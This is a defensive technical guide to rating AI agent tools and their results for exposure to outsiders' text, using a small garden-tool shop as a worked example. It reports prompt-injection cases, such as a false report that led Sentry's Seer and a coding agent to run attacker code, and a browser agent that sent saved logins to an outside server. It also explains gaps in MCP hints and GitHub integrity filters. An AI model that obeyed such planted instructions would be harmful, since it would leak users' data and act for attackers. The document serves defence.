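In the delivery example, the reviewer would start with the "comment" column and might find four processes that write to it.

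| Process that writes the comment | Where it gets the text | Where the path ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly job | Delivery notes from the checkout | A customer |
| Returns program | Six reasons listed in its code | A fixed value |
| Warehouse screen | Comments that staff type | An employee |
| Support agent | Its summaries of customers' emails | A customer |

Two of the paths end at a customer, so the tool exposes the model to third-party text. The employee's path needs rechecking if staff sometimes paste in messages from drivers or customers.

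Reviewers often stop tracing a text's source too early, at the nightly job or the account it uses. Stopping at another agent is just as much a mistake. SecurityWeek describes a further test in which Tenet sent a false report to Sentry, and Sentry's AI agent, Seer, adopted the fix proposed in the report. Seer passed the fix to a coding agent, which trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. A reviewer who stopped at Seer would have missed the outsider who wrote the report.

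The reviewer should also ask about processes that no longer run. A shop may have replaced its order system years ago but kept the customers' notes from it.

Sometimes the reviewer can't trace the whole path because a vendor runs the tool. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry (16.0%) offered a remote connection but no downloadable package or link to the source code. For such tools, the researchers distinguish flaws that every program matching the tool's description would have from flaws that only some would have. A tool described as returning "the customer's delivery note" must return customers' text, while one described as returning "an order summary" might not. Their method keeps the uncertain cases for later checking, and a reviewer can do the same by recording the tool as exposing until the vendor shows otherwise.

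The classification can go out of date even if the tool doesn't change. For example, if the shop starts selling through an online marketplace, the marketplace's buyers may be able to write delivery notes that reach the comment column. Whoever approves the new connection should tell the person who maintains the classification.

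## How to rate a single tool

After tracing who writes each field in a tool's result, a reviewer needs to give the tool a rating that somebody else can check. Two research teams published rating schemes in 2026. Sequeira and Iqbal sort whole tools into three classes for their monitoring system, Agent-Sentry. Zhang and colleagues rate each path through which outside text could reach the model, and their program, MCPSEC, does this automatically. Sorting whole tools is quicker, but rating paths shows why a tool received its rating and what would change it.

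### Three classes of tool

Agent-Sentry's classes, introduced earlier, are trusted retrieval (`get_contacts` in an email agent), untrusted retrieval (`read_emails`) and action (`send_emails`).

Sequeira and Iqbal call a retrieval tool trusted if the agent's own system fully controls it, as an email program controls its contact list. Elsewhere, they call a tool untrusted if people outside the user's trust boundary wrote what it returns. These descriptions conflict when a program stores text that a stranger wrote, such as an email quoted in a draft. A reviewer should go by who wrote the text, because a stranger's instruction works the same way wherever the program stores it.

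Misclassifying a tool can weaken several of Agent-Sentry's checks. The system records which tool supplied each value in a proposed action and counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row the value has passed through. It also gives the list of untrusted tools to a second model, which judges actions the earlier checks could not settle.

The scheme assumes that only untrusted retrieval tools can return an attacker's text. But the Slack tool described earlier, an action tool that changes a user group, also returns the group's whole record, which can include a description that somebody else wrote. A reviewer can avoid this problem by making separate records of what a tool can change and whose text it returns.

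### Four axes for each path

Zhang and colleagues use these levels:

| Axis | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How intact the text arrives | Word for word | (no medium level) | Summarised or reduced |
| Who can write it | Anyone, without logging in, including through published software packages | Someone with an account or role on the platform | Only someone with local access |
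| Whether the output can express an instruction | Free-form text | (no medium level) | Hashes, identifiers or fixed categories |
| Whether anything filters it | No explicit defence | Truncation or a length limit | Escaping, filtering or redaction |

The levels describe risk, so a tool that filters nothing is rated high on the last axis.

A reviewer shouldn't add or average the levels, because a low level on one axis can be enough to close a path. Constrained output closes a path by itself, and an effective filter can too, but a summary may still contain an instruction. If a tool has several paths, the most exposing one determines its rating.

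The medium access level covers barriers as different as a free account that takes a minute to open and a role that only an administrator can grant, so the reviewer should note which one an outsider would need. The scale also doesn't account for whom the user trusts for the task, so the reviewer should exclude trusted authors before choosing a level.

### Twelve tools rated

Suppose Lena runs a small company that sells garden tools online. Its mobile app has a public issue tracker where anyone with a free account can write. Customers need an account to place an order. Lena's agent has twelve tools. For the agent's tasks, she trusts her two employees but not customers, suppliers or strangers.

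| Tool | What it returns | Agent-Sentry class | How text arrives | Outsiders who can affect it | Form of output | Filtering | Exposing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | Titles, addresses and snippets, each cut to 200 characters | Untrusted | Intact | Anyone | Free text | Partial | Yes |
| `fetch_page` | A page's full text | Untrusted | Intact | Anyone | Free text | None | Yes |
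| `read_email` | A whole message | Untrusted | Intact | Anyone | Free text | None | Yes |
| `send_email` | A message number and status | Action | No outside text | Nobody | Constrained | Not needed | No |
| `list_contacts` | Names and addresses | Trusted | Intact | Anyone Lena has answered | Free text | None | Yes |
| `read_calendar` | Titles, times and descriptions | Untrusted | Intact | Anyone | Free text | None | Yes |
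| `read_issue` | Title, body, comments, labels and status | Untrusted | Intact | Account holders | Free text | None | Yes |
| `post_comment` | The new comment's number | Action | No outside text | Nobody | Constrained | Not needed | No |
| `read_file` | Any file on Lena's computer | Untrusted | Intact | Anyone | Free text | None | Yes |
| `query_orders` | Any column of the orders table | Untrusted | Intact | Customers | Free text | None | Yes |
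| `get_error_log` | Log entries, including request headers | Untrusted | Intact | Anyone | Free text | None | Yes |
| `get_balance` | An amount and a currency code | Trusted | Reduced | Customers, by paying | Constrained | None | No |

Nine of the twelve tools are exposing. The two schemes disagree only about `list_contacts`, whose class in the table follows Sequeira and Iqbal's example. Lena's mail program saves everyone she replies to as a contact, under whatever name the sender chose. A stranger who gets a reply from her can therefore put a short text in her contact list. If she typed every name herself, `list_contacts` would not be exposing.

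Other ratings also depend on the setup. `read_calendar` is open to anyone because Lena's calendar adds invitations as soon as they arrive. `read_file` can open her downloads folder, so the table gives its worst-case rating. `post_comment` returns only a number, but another developer's version might return the whole discussion and would then need the same rating as `read_issue`. A reviewer should rate the version the operator has installed and keep a sample result with the rating.

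### Rating `read_issue`

The tracker assigns each issue's number and status, and Lena's employees choose its labels from a list. Whoever opens the issue writes the title and body, and any account holder can add a comment. These three free-text fields need the closest attention.

- The tool returns these fields word for word, so the text arrives intact.
- An outsider needs an account, which puts access at the medium level. The account is free, so the reviewer should add that almost anyone can get one.
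- All three fields hold free text and can express an instruction.
- The tool filters nothing.

The tool is therefore exposing. Lena's employees write most of the comments, but this doesn't change the rating because strangers can comment too. A version that returned only the number, status and labels would not be exposing. The agent could still use it to count open faults, but not to work out what caused one.

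If the operator instead adds a filter that admits only text written by Lena's employees, the reviewer should test the filter from an outside account before changing the rating.

### Rating `query_orders`

The classification table lists the orders tool as untrusted because the ratings are based on authorship, and customers type the delivery notes and their own names. A reviewer who used Sequeira and Iqbal's description of trust as control by the system might class the tool as trusted, because the company's own program manages the orders table and only staff can log in to the database.

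The notes reach the model word for word as free text, and nothing filters them. An outsider needs a customer account to leave a note, but anyone can open one. If the checkout limited notes to 250 characters, the filtering would be rated partial instead of none, but the tool would still be exposing because an instruction can easily fit in 250 characters.

A query that counts last week's orders returns only a number, but the rating is based on the tool's worst case. Text the agent has already read could even lead it to request the notes.

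Lena's developer could add a second tool, `query_order_status`, that returns only order numbers, dates, depots and delivery statuses. These values have strict formats, so the new tool would not count as exposing. The developer must enforce the limit in the database or in ordinary code, and should apply it to the columns the query reads. Checking the column names in the result isn't enough, because a query can return the delivery notes under the heading "status".

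### Rating `get_balance`

This tool returns an amount, such as 4,210.55, and a three-letter currency code. Customers can change the amount by paying for orders, so outsiders influence the result. The bank combines their payments into one total, which the tool returns unfiltered.

The tool is not exposing, because its output can't express an instruction. A customer who pays €12.50 changes some digits but can't add words. An average of the four levels might wrongly suggest a moderate risk, because the tool is rated high for filtering and medium for access.

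A small addition to a tool that returns a bank balance could change its rating. Many banks let a payer attach a short reference to a transfer. If the tool also returned the latest transaction, it might include that reference, and the payer could then send free text to the model. The reviewer should also check the result of a failed call, because an error message may contain text that a normal result doesn't.

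`get_balance` isn't exposing, but it can still create risks. The balance is private, and an agent that also has a tool for sending data out could leak it. An outsider might also mislead the agent by making a real payment, for example if the agent approves refunds whenever the balance passes a certain amount.

### How MCPSEC rates tools from their descriptions

MCPSEC reads only what an MCP server publishes about its tools: their names, descriptions and input formats. It doesn't see the code or call the tools. This lets it assess servers that a reviewer can't inspect or may not test. It works in four steps:

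1. A language model lists the data sources and stores that the tools probably use. It includes uncertain ones, such as a cache that the description doesn't mention, to avoid missing a path.
2. The model predicts, for each tool, which way data moves, whether an outsider could have written any of it, and how the tool changes it.
3. Ordinary code joins these predictions into paths and discards any that don't connect an outside source to the tool's output.
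4. The model rates each remaining path on the four axes. If it judges a path vulnerable, it writes a short scenario that says who could place text where and how that text would reach the agent.

MCPSEC flags a tool if at least one path qualifies. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the analysis cost $1.65 per server on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 20 servers chosen at random from 86 popular ones. They took at most ten tools from each server, which gave 177 of the servers' 612 tools.

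| Group of servers | Examples | Servers | Tools offered | Tools sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, web pages and documents | Firecrawl, Brave Search | 6 | 47 | 43 |
| Browsers | Playwright, Chrome DevTools | 4 | 117 | 36 |
| Collaboration services | GitHub, Slack, Notion | 7 | 388 | 69 |
| Infrastructure and data platforms | Supabase, Sentry | 3 | 60 | 29 |

The ten-tool limit gives large servers less weight in the sample. A GitLab server with 117 tools counts about as much as a search server with ten, so the share of vulnerable tools in the sample isn't an estimate of the share among all 612 tools. All 20 servers are open source, so the researchers could check MCPSEC's predictions against the code. Less popular or closed-source servers may have different weaknesses.

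### Checking the ratings against code and real results

MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools. The research team then checked each flagged tool in three stages, with more evidence each time. At least two people assessed every tool, and they agreed on 83.3% of the judgements before discussing their differences.

| Evidence | What the reviewers judged | Result for the 143 flagged tools |
|---|---|---|
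| Description only | Whether the scenario was plausible | 85.3% plausible |
| Source code as well | Whether it was still plausible | 105 plausible, 3 partly plausible, 35 implausible |
| Results of harmless test calls | How much outside data reached the output | 16 word for word, 88 modified, 20 metadata only, 19 none |

"Modified" includes tools that selected some fields or changed the layout but kept text that could hold an instruction. The modified group and the 16 tools that returned text word for word make up the 104 tools (72.7%) that could pass an outsider's text to the model.

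Of the 143 tools, 132 had no filtering in their source code, five had partial filtering and six had effective filtering. The reviewers judged the scenarios for all six tools with effective filtering implausible. More often, a scenario failed because the tool happened to discard the outside text, reducing it to something like an identifier or a count. This was a factor in 24 of the 38 scenarios that were implausible or only partly plausible. An update that adds a description to the result can remove this protection, so reviewers should rate such a tool again whenever its output changes.

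The comparison with the code also shows which axes a reviewer can judge from a description. The researchers rated the tools themselves, and their agreement with MCPSEC's ratings on whether the output could express an instruction fell from 86.7% with descriptions alone to 62.9% once they had read the code. Agreement on how intact the text arrived fell from 83.9% to 67.1%. Descriptions often give a tool's purpose without specifying exactly what it returns, which a sample result can show.

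Clearing tools based on a predicted rating is risky. Among tools that returned some outside data in the test calls, MCPSEC had rated 27.1% of those with plausible scenarios (about 26 tools) and 88.0% of those with implausible scenarios (about 22) as returning only reduced text. A reviewer who had cleared all 48 would have been wrong about more than half of them, judging by the researchers' reading of the code.

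### Confirmed cases and unconfirmed tools

The researchers next looked for tools they could confirm as vulnerable, including ones MCPSEC hadn't flagged. They put a harmless marker word in a source they controlled, such as an issue or a message, and checked whether the tool returned it. If it did, they replaced the marker with a planted instruction inside their own copy of the server. This kept the instruction off public services, where a stranger's agent might have read it.

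They confirmed 95 tools in this way. MCPSEC, the field-by-field reviewer described earlier, had flagged 94 of them, and the baseline that judged whole tools had flagged 81. The baseline gave GPT-5.4 the same descriptions and rating scale and let it revise its answer. Revision added little, since a version that answered only once flagged 80.

The baseline classified merging a pull request or looking up a user's profile as a trusted exchange with the platform, so it did not account for pull request titles and profile biographies, which other users can write. A reviewer can make the same mistake, for example by rating a "get user" tool as safe because the platform manages the accounts.

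Because MCPSEC also flagged more tools, the last column below divides the confirmed cases that each method found by all the tools it flagged.

| Method | Tools flagged | Confirmed cases found, out of 95 | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSEC with GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 66% |
| MCPSEC with Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 62% |
| MCPSEC with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 58% |
| Baseline with GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 83% |
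| Flagging every tool | 177 | 95 | 54% |

As the last row shows, a method can find every confirmed case without telling any tools apart. The number of cases found is therefore little use without the number of wrong flags, which we can't get from this study because the 82 unconfirmed tools haven't been proven safe. Some returned no outside content, but the researchers couldn't test others without paying for access or risking an irreversible change. They also left tools unconfirmed when they couldn't rule out a path for outside content.

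The percentages in the table are thus lower bounds on precision, which is the share of flagged tools that are truly vulnerable. If the 35 flagged tools with implausible scenarios were all false alarms, MCPSEC's precision with GPT-5.4 would be at most 76%. But a tool with an implausible scenario can still be vulnerable through another path, so that limit is uncertain.

MCPSEC's results support using descriptions to decide which tools an operator examines first. They give weaker support for installing a tool just because the program didn't flag it. MCPSEC analyzes one tool at a time, so it doesn't cover text that passes through several tools or stays in an agent's memory.

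### Exposure and measured attack success

A confirmed case means that a path exists, not that a model obeyed the text. Zhang and colleagues carried out an attack through one path, using a browser tool, a web page they controlled and invented login details. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but the agent followed instructions on it and sent the browser's saved login data to an outside server. This shows that the path was usable with one locally run model, but not how often attacks would succeed through the other paths.

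Another way to rate a tool is to measure how often attacks through it succeed. Researchers plant instructions where the tool will read them, run an agent many times and count the runs in which the attacker achieves the goal.

The attack success rate depends heavily on the model, as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Li and colleagues' benchmark showed. Sequeira and Iqbal needed examples of successful attacks, but fewer than 5% succeeded with Qwen 3.5-35B in their Workspace and GitHub environments, so they added runs with GPT-OSS:120B. A reviewer who rated the Workspace and GitHub tools by the Qwen results alone would have thought they were fairly safe.

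The wording of a planted instruction also affects whether an attack succeeds. Sequeira and Iqbal collected 532 successful attacks that used one style of instruction, 78 that used a much shorter style and 65 that used a third. They don't report how many attempts produced each total, so the counts aren't success rates, but they suggest that testing only one style could badly underestimate the risk.

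A high measured rate of successful attacks is strong evidence that a tool is dangerous. A low rate is weaker evidence that it is safe, because a real attacker can try attacks that the testers didn't include.

An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

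If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, fifty independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy of it. Still, the calculation shows why access matters even with a strong model. A stranger can send Lena fifty emails for almost nothing, but placing fifty orders to get fifty delivery notes into her database would cost much more and attract attention.

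An operator can use exposure to decide which tools need controls, since the rating stays valid until the tool or its authors change. Attack success is more useful for choosing between models or checking whether a defence works. If a model's developer publishes attack success rates for browsing, email or coding tools, the operator should record them separately from the tool's exposure rating, along with the model, the date and the defences in use. The operator also shouldn't apply a rate measured with a browser to an email tool, because the attacker's text reaches the model in a different form and context.

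### Snyk's third-party content warning

Commercial scanners run a version of the exposure check. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, finds the agents, MCP servers and skills installed on a computer. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with program files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. One of the scanner's warnings, W011, concerns third-party content.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* for the scanner mcp-scan defines W011 as a warning about skills designed to read untrusted public sources, such as arbitrary websites or social media. The definition probably applies to Snyk's scanner too, because that scanner still saves its results under the name "mcp-scan", and a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists W011 for skills under "Untrusted Content".

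The documentation associates W011 with skills, so it may not appear for every MCP tool that exposes a model to third-party content. Invariant Labs calls such a tool an "untrusted content tool" in its warnings about dangerous combinations of tools.

Read literally, the definition also leaves out some third-party content. A company's orders database isn't a public source, although customers write some of its text. In practice, Snyk sometimes judges content by who wrote it. Snyk's June audit *github-autonomous-worker* (2026) says that people other than the operating user write the GitHub issues and comments that the skill reads. By that standard, even a trusted colleague's comment would count as third-party content, so an operator may have to dismiss some warnings.

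Snyk attaches a score to each warning. The following audits all give a medium risk level:

| Audit | What the skill reads | W011 score |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk's *security-dependency-scanning* (2026) | Arbitrary websites | 1.00 |
| Snyk's *github-autonomous-worker* | GitHub issues and comments | 0.95 |
| Snyk's *GitHub Actions Integration for Agentic Workflows* (2026) | GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 0.90 |
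| Snyk's *github* (2026) | GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 0.85 |
| Snyk's *github-issues* (2026) | GitHub issues and comments | 0.75 |
| Snyk's *code-security* (2026) | Package information and vulnerability notices | 0.70 |

The scores of 0.95 and 0.75 come from audits, less than a day apart, of two skills that read issues and comments by other GitHub users. The audits don't show how the scores are calculated, so the gap might reflect how often each skill reads such text or variation in how the scanner assigns scores. An operator can use W011 to find skills that need a closer look, but shouldn't treat a skill that scores 0.75 as safer than one that scores 0.95.

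The written explanation is more useful than the score because it often names the fields or commands that bring in outside text. The reviewer can then trace them and rate them on the four axes. Saving the explanation along with the code is also worthwhile, since TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan* page warns that the scanner's output is experimental and may change.

Running the scanner can be risky because it may have to start an MCP server to read its tool descriptions, which means running the commands in the server's configuration file. Snyk recommends doing this in an isolated environment if the operator doesn't trust the configuration. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, which says it doesn't store or log what the tools return. Before turning the rating into an annotation that other software can read, an operator still has to look at a sample result to see whether `query_orders`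 returns customers' delivery notes.

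## How to label tools and the items they return

Once a reviewer has rated a tool, the operator can record the rating as a label that other software reads. A tool label is part of the tool's definition and covers everything the tool might return. An item label covers a single email, issue or comment, so it can distinguish a colleague's comment from a stranger's in the same result. MCP has had tool labels since 2025, but it has no standard way to mark how much an item's author is trusted.

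### The four hints in MCP

Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are called annotations. Since the March 26, 2025 revision, a server has been able to give each tool a display title and four yes-or-no hints. The maintainers' post on annotations lists a default for each hint, which applies when the server's developer leaves that hint out.

| Hint | What "yes" means | Default | What a client might do on "yes" |
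|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data and reach the outside world. But many servers don't provide annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. When the maintainers wrote their post, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations when asking for approval.

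A read-only tool can still bring in hostile text. `read_email` and `fetch_page` change nothing, so an honest developer would mark both as read-only. According to Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, most MCP clients approve such calls without asking the user. Text from strangers therefore usually enters the context without the user's confirmation. Asking first would do little good, because the user can't judge an email before the tool returns it.

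### Why `openWorldHint` is a poor record of exposure

`openWorldHint` covers two different risks. It is true for a search tool because the tool returns pages written by third parties, and for an email-sending tool because the tool can send data out. In a post dated March 13, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a proposed `egressHint`, which would mark only tools that can send data outside the system. With `openWorldHint` alone, a client can't tell whether to check what a tool returns or where it sends data.

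Developers also have to decide what counts as outside. The maintainers note that it could mean anything beyond the local machine or beyond the company's network. They suggest using the hint as a cue to check a tool's output. Outreach, a sales software company, answers "yes" for all its MCP tools because they all contact Outreach's servers. That reading is reasonable, but under it a tool that returns a customer's email gets the same answer as one that returns only a count.

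Five of the tools from Lena's garden shop show how much these readings differ from exposure. In the table, we assume her orders database runs on the company's own server.

| Tool | Returns outsiders' text? | Reaches beyond her computer? | Reaches beyond the company's network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `query_orders` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_file` | Yes | No | No |
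| `send_email` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `get_balance` | No | Yes | Yes |

If a client used either reading of "outside" to choose which results to check, it would skip `read_file`, even though Lena's downloads folder contains strangers' documents. It would check `get_balance`, which returns only an amount and a currency code. An operator should record exposure in its own field rather than infer it from `openWorldHint`.

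### WebMCP's hint for untrusted content

WebMCP, which Google is testing in Chrome, has such a field, called `untrustedContentHint`. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, such as one that returns a product's reviews. In guidance last updated on September 1, 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends the hint for tools that return user-generated content or data from an external source. A shop would put it on its review tool but not on a tool that adds a kettle to the basket and returns a confirmation, even though both contact the same server. Another hint, `consequentialHint`, marks significant actions such as booking travel or transferring money.

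The guidance only asks developers to consider adding the hint, so a tool without it may still return third-party text. Developers also decide what is untrusted from the website's point of view, so a shop might leave the hint off a tool that returns its own product descriptions. A reviewer should still rate that tool as exposing, because the shop is a third party to the person using the agent.

### The proposed trust and sensitivity annotations

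The proposal SEP-1913 would let MCP servers label results as well as tools. According to Model Context Protocol, GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. A November 2025 note in the discussion of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, lists labels a server could attach to show whether data is sensitive or private, whether it came from the open world, whether it involves malicious activity, and whom to attribute it to. A search tool could label each result separately.

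The labels would also accumulate as an agent worked. Under the rules Model Context Protocol describes, a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, a "yes" from any source would remain a "yes", and the list of attributions would grow. If Lena's agent read a private order and then a stranger's issue, the session would count as both private and open-world from then on.

MCP has not adopted the proposal. A May 2026 copy of MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* does not include SEP-1913 among its 32 final and four accepted proposals. In July, MCP still listed it as a draft, meaning that it had a sponsor and was under informal review. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what is new in the July 28 specification, mentions no change to tool annotations.

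In November, the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations still listed as an open question whether the protocol should label results at all, and the group can only make recommendations. The protocol's roadmap sets a target of March 30, 2027 for the next specification, so operators shouldn't count on standard result labels before then.

An operator who runs both the server and the client doesn't have to wait. A tool's definition can include custom metadata, so Lena's developer could add a field such as `com.example/thirdPartyText` and have her own client read it. Ready-made clients will ignore a field they don't recognise. The maintainers encourage such trials and would like proposals to include evidence from real use.

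Two changes in the July specification affect how an application should handle labels. A server now sets how long a client may reuse its list of tools, so a client might keep using an old annotation for a while after the server's developer has corrected it. MCP also no longer has sessions, so an application that accumulates labels over a conversation has to keep track of that conversation itself.

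### Can a client use a hint it can't trust?

A server's developer writes its annotations, and MCP doesn't check them. A dishonest developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol describes how developers raised this problem when they first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought annotations would be useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client would do with untrusted ones. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's title.

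The specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers defend this compromise partly by arguing that some servers deserve trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login knows who wrote the annotations and can base rules on them. In practice, most clients treat installing a server as proof of trust, so a server that someone found on a forum may get the same treatment as the company's own.

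The maintainers also recommend enforcing guarantees outside the labels. If a tool must never send data out, the operator should block its network access or run it in a sandbox, neither of which depends on what the server's developer wrote. These controls work well for limiting a tool's actions. They are less complete for exposure to third-party content, because a sandbox that stops a tool from contacting a stranger's server still can't establish who wrote the delivery notes in a database.

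A client can accept any server's warning that a tool returns strangers' text, because a false warning only wastes some effort on checking harmless output. It should accept an assurance to the contrary only from servers that the operator has vetted, because a false assurance may lead it to skip a check it needed. For `openWorldHint`, this leads to the same result as Hosmer's rule, because a client that ignores the hint falls back on the default, which is already a warning.

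A server vetted for honesty can still have wrong labels, because an honest developer can misjudge a tool such as `query_orders`. The operator should rate each tool from a sample result, compare that rating with the server's annotation, and keep their own rating where the two differ.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system in which every call between the agent and its MCP servers passes through a gateway that stores a label for each tool. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and whoever deploys the agent can change them. The labels record whether a tool reads from or writes to confidential places, so an operator would have to add another label to record exposure to third-party content.

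The gateway can enforce rules without the model's cooperation. In a case study based on Invariant Labs' GitHub attack, it marked the session as public once the agent had read the public issues, then blocked the agent's attempt to read a private repository. One case can't show how often the rule would interrupt ordinary work, but the rule would stop an agent that needed private library code to fix a publicly reported bug. The design also assumes that the tools behave correctly, so it doesn't solve the problem of a dishonest server.

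In the same case, no single label fits every call to GitHub's file-reading tool, because it can open both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either splitting it into one tool for each kind of repository or having it return a label with each result. Splitting keeps the labels fixed but relies on the model to choose the right tool. Splitting also wouldn't help with an issue thread, where an employee and a stranger may have written consecutive comments.

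### GitHub's integrity levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case, labels each item separately. GitHub sorts issues, comments, pull requests and commits into five integrity levels, here from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits in the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by the repository's owners, members and collaborators, by trusted bots, or by users the project has listed as trusted; pull requests from within a public repository; everything in a private repository |
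| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including items by people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items by users the project has blocked |

A project sets a minimum level for each workflow. When the agent calls a GitHub tool, a program outside the model works out the level of each returned item and removes those below the minimum before they reach the model. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains why the designers used author-based labels in addition to filters that look for hostile wording. Attackers can rephrase their text to get past a wording filter, but that doesn't change their relationship to the project.

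Suppose Lena's app has a public repository on GitHub containing these five items:

1. A pull request in which an outside programmer corrected the date format. Lena's employee Tomas merged it last month.
2. A comment by Tomas asking for larger buttons on the payment screen.
3. An issue from the same outside programmer, who has noticed that the app drains the battery.
4. An issue from a customer with a new account, who was charged twice after tapping "Pay" twice.
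5. A comment advertising cheap watches, from an account Lena has blocked.

The table shows which items the agent would receive under each minimum.

| Item | Level | Minimum "merged" | Minimum "approved" | Minimum "unapproved" | Minimum "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date fix | Merged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Larger buttons | Approved | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Battery drain | Unapproved | No | No | Yes | Yes |
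| 4. Double charge | None | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Watches | Blocked | No | No | No | No |

"Approved" is the default minimum for public repositories. It removes the advertisement, but also two genuine fault reports, including the double charge, which is probably the most urgent item on the list. An agent that sorts incoming reports would need the minimum set to "none", and Lena would then have to limit what the agent can do with what it reads.

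An outsider wrote the merged pull request. Tomas presumably read the code before merging it, but he may not have read the description carefully, and the level covers the whole pull request. A reviewer who relies on the "merged" level should check that the project's review process includes the description.

Lena can make exceptions without lowering the minimum. She could list the outside programmer as a trusted user, which would raise the battery report to "approved". She could also choose a label for approving single issues and have Tomas add it to the customer's report. GitHub then takes the higher of the item's original level and "approved":

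$$\max(\text{none},\ \text{approved}) = \text{approved}$$

A project can also define refusal labels, which override approvals, and a block overrides everything else. If somebody had put a refusal label on the double-charge report, it would have stayed at "none" even after Tomas approved it.

Some workflows run a script before the agent starts, for example to collect recent issues. GitHub applies the minimum level to these scripts, but not the exceptions set by the lists of trusted and blocked users or by the approval and refusal labels. A script could therefore collect an item that has a refusal label and copy it into the agent's prompt, so the agent would see it despite the label. Operators should check what these scripts pass to the agent.

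For each item it removes, the filter logs the tool, the author and the reason. An operator can start with "approved", then read the log after a week to see which reports the agent missed. The operator can't use the log to find the opposite mistake, where an outsider's text was labeled with too high a level and reached the agent.

### A customer's message in a private repository

GitHub's rule that everything in a private repository counts as "approved" is a likely source of that mistake. The rule works well for text that people in the repository wrote themselves, since somebody has given each of them access and strangers can't post there.

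Suppose Lena has a private repository where her employees discuss complaints. A customer named Mira emails to say that her pruning saw arrived without its blade guard, and Tomas pastes her message into a new issue. GitHub rates the issue as "approved" because the repository is private. A workflow that sets "approved" as its minimum would pass Mira's email to the agent, including any instructions in it.

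Mira didn't need an account, and Tomas did nothing unusual. The rule fails because it is based on who can post, while exposure depends on who wrote the text. In a public repository, Tomas's status would have given the issue the same level. Private repositories also have no minimum level by default, so unless Lena has set one, the agent would receive the issue whatever its level.

A refusal label can correct this. If Lena has listed a label such as "contains customer text" as a refusal label and Tomas adds it to the issue, the issue drops to "none" and a minimum of "approved" removes it. The support desk's integration could add the label automatically to every ticket it creates, which is more reliable than asking employees to remember.

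The correction also hides Tomas's request, because the label covers the whole issue. He could avoid this by putting Mira's email in one issue, with the refusal label, and his request in another. The agent would then learn that order 5127 needs a blade guard without reading Mira's words. GitHub Next acknowledges the related weakness that an intruder who takes over a maintainer's account can post text that the system will still rate as "approved".

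### How labels combine in a summary

Agents often produce new text from several items, and that text needs a label too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES system, gives a rule for choosing it. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label, either public ($L$, for low) or secret ($H$, for high).

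The rule orders each pair of values from less to more restrictive, so $T$ comes before $U$ and $L$ before $H$. When software combines two pieces of data, it gives the result the more restrictive value for each label. The paper writes this operation, called a join, as $\sqcup$.

Suppose Lena asks for a summary that draws on Tomas's public comment about the buttons, her own confidential price list and the customer's public issue about the double charge. Their labels combine as follows:

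$$(T,L)\ \sqcup\ (T,H)\ \sqcup\ (U,L) = (U,H)$$

The summary is untrusted because a customer wrote one of its sources, and secret because the price list is secret. None of the three sources had both labels. An agent that emailed the summary to a supplier could leak Lena's prices, and the customer's text could have influenced the email's contents.

The rule is strict because ordinary software can't tell from the finished summary whether the model ignored the customer's issue when writing it. It is therefore safest to assume that any source could have affected any sentence.

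With GitHub's levels, the same reasoning would give a summary the lowest level of any item it used. But GitHub's published rules base a comment's level on the account that posted it, so a summary that an agent posts as a comment can get a higher level. GitHub Next says the built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, so a Copilot comment that quotes a stranger's issue would count as "approved". Another agent could then read the stranger's words even though the filter had removed the original issue. An operator with several agents should have them put a refusal label on anything they write after reading outsiders' text.

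The drawback of combining labels strictly is that one untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted. If one item in ten contains outsiders' text, a summary of 20 items picked at random has only a 12% chance of staying trusted ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). In an agent that reads widely, nearly everything soon has the most restrictive labels, and any rule based on them will apply to nearly every action.

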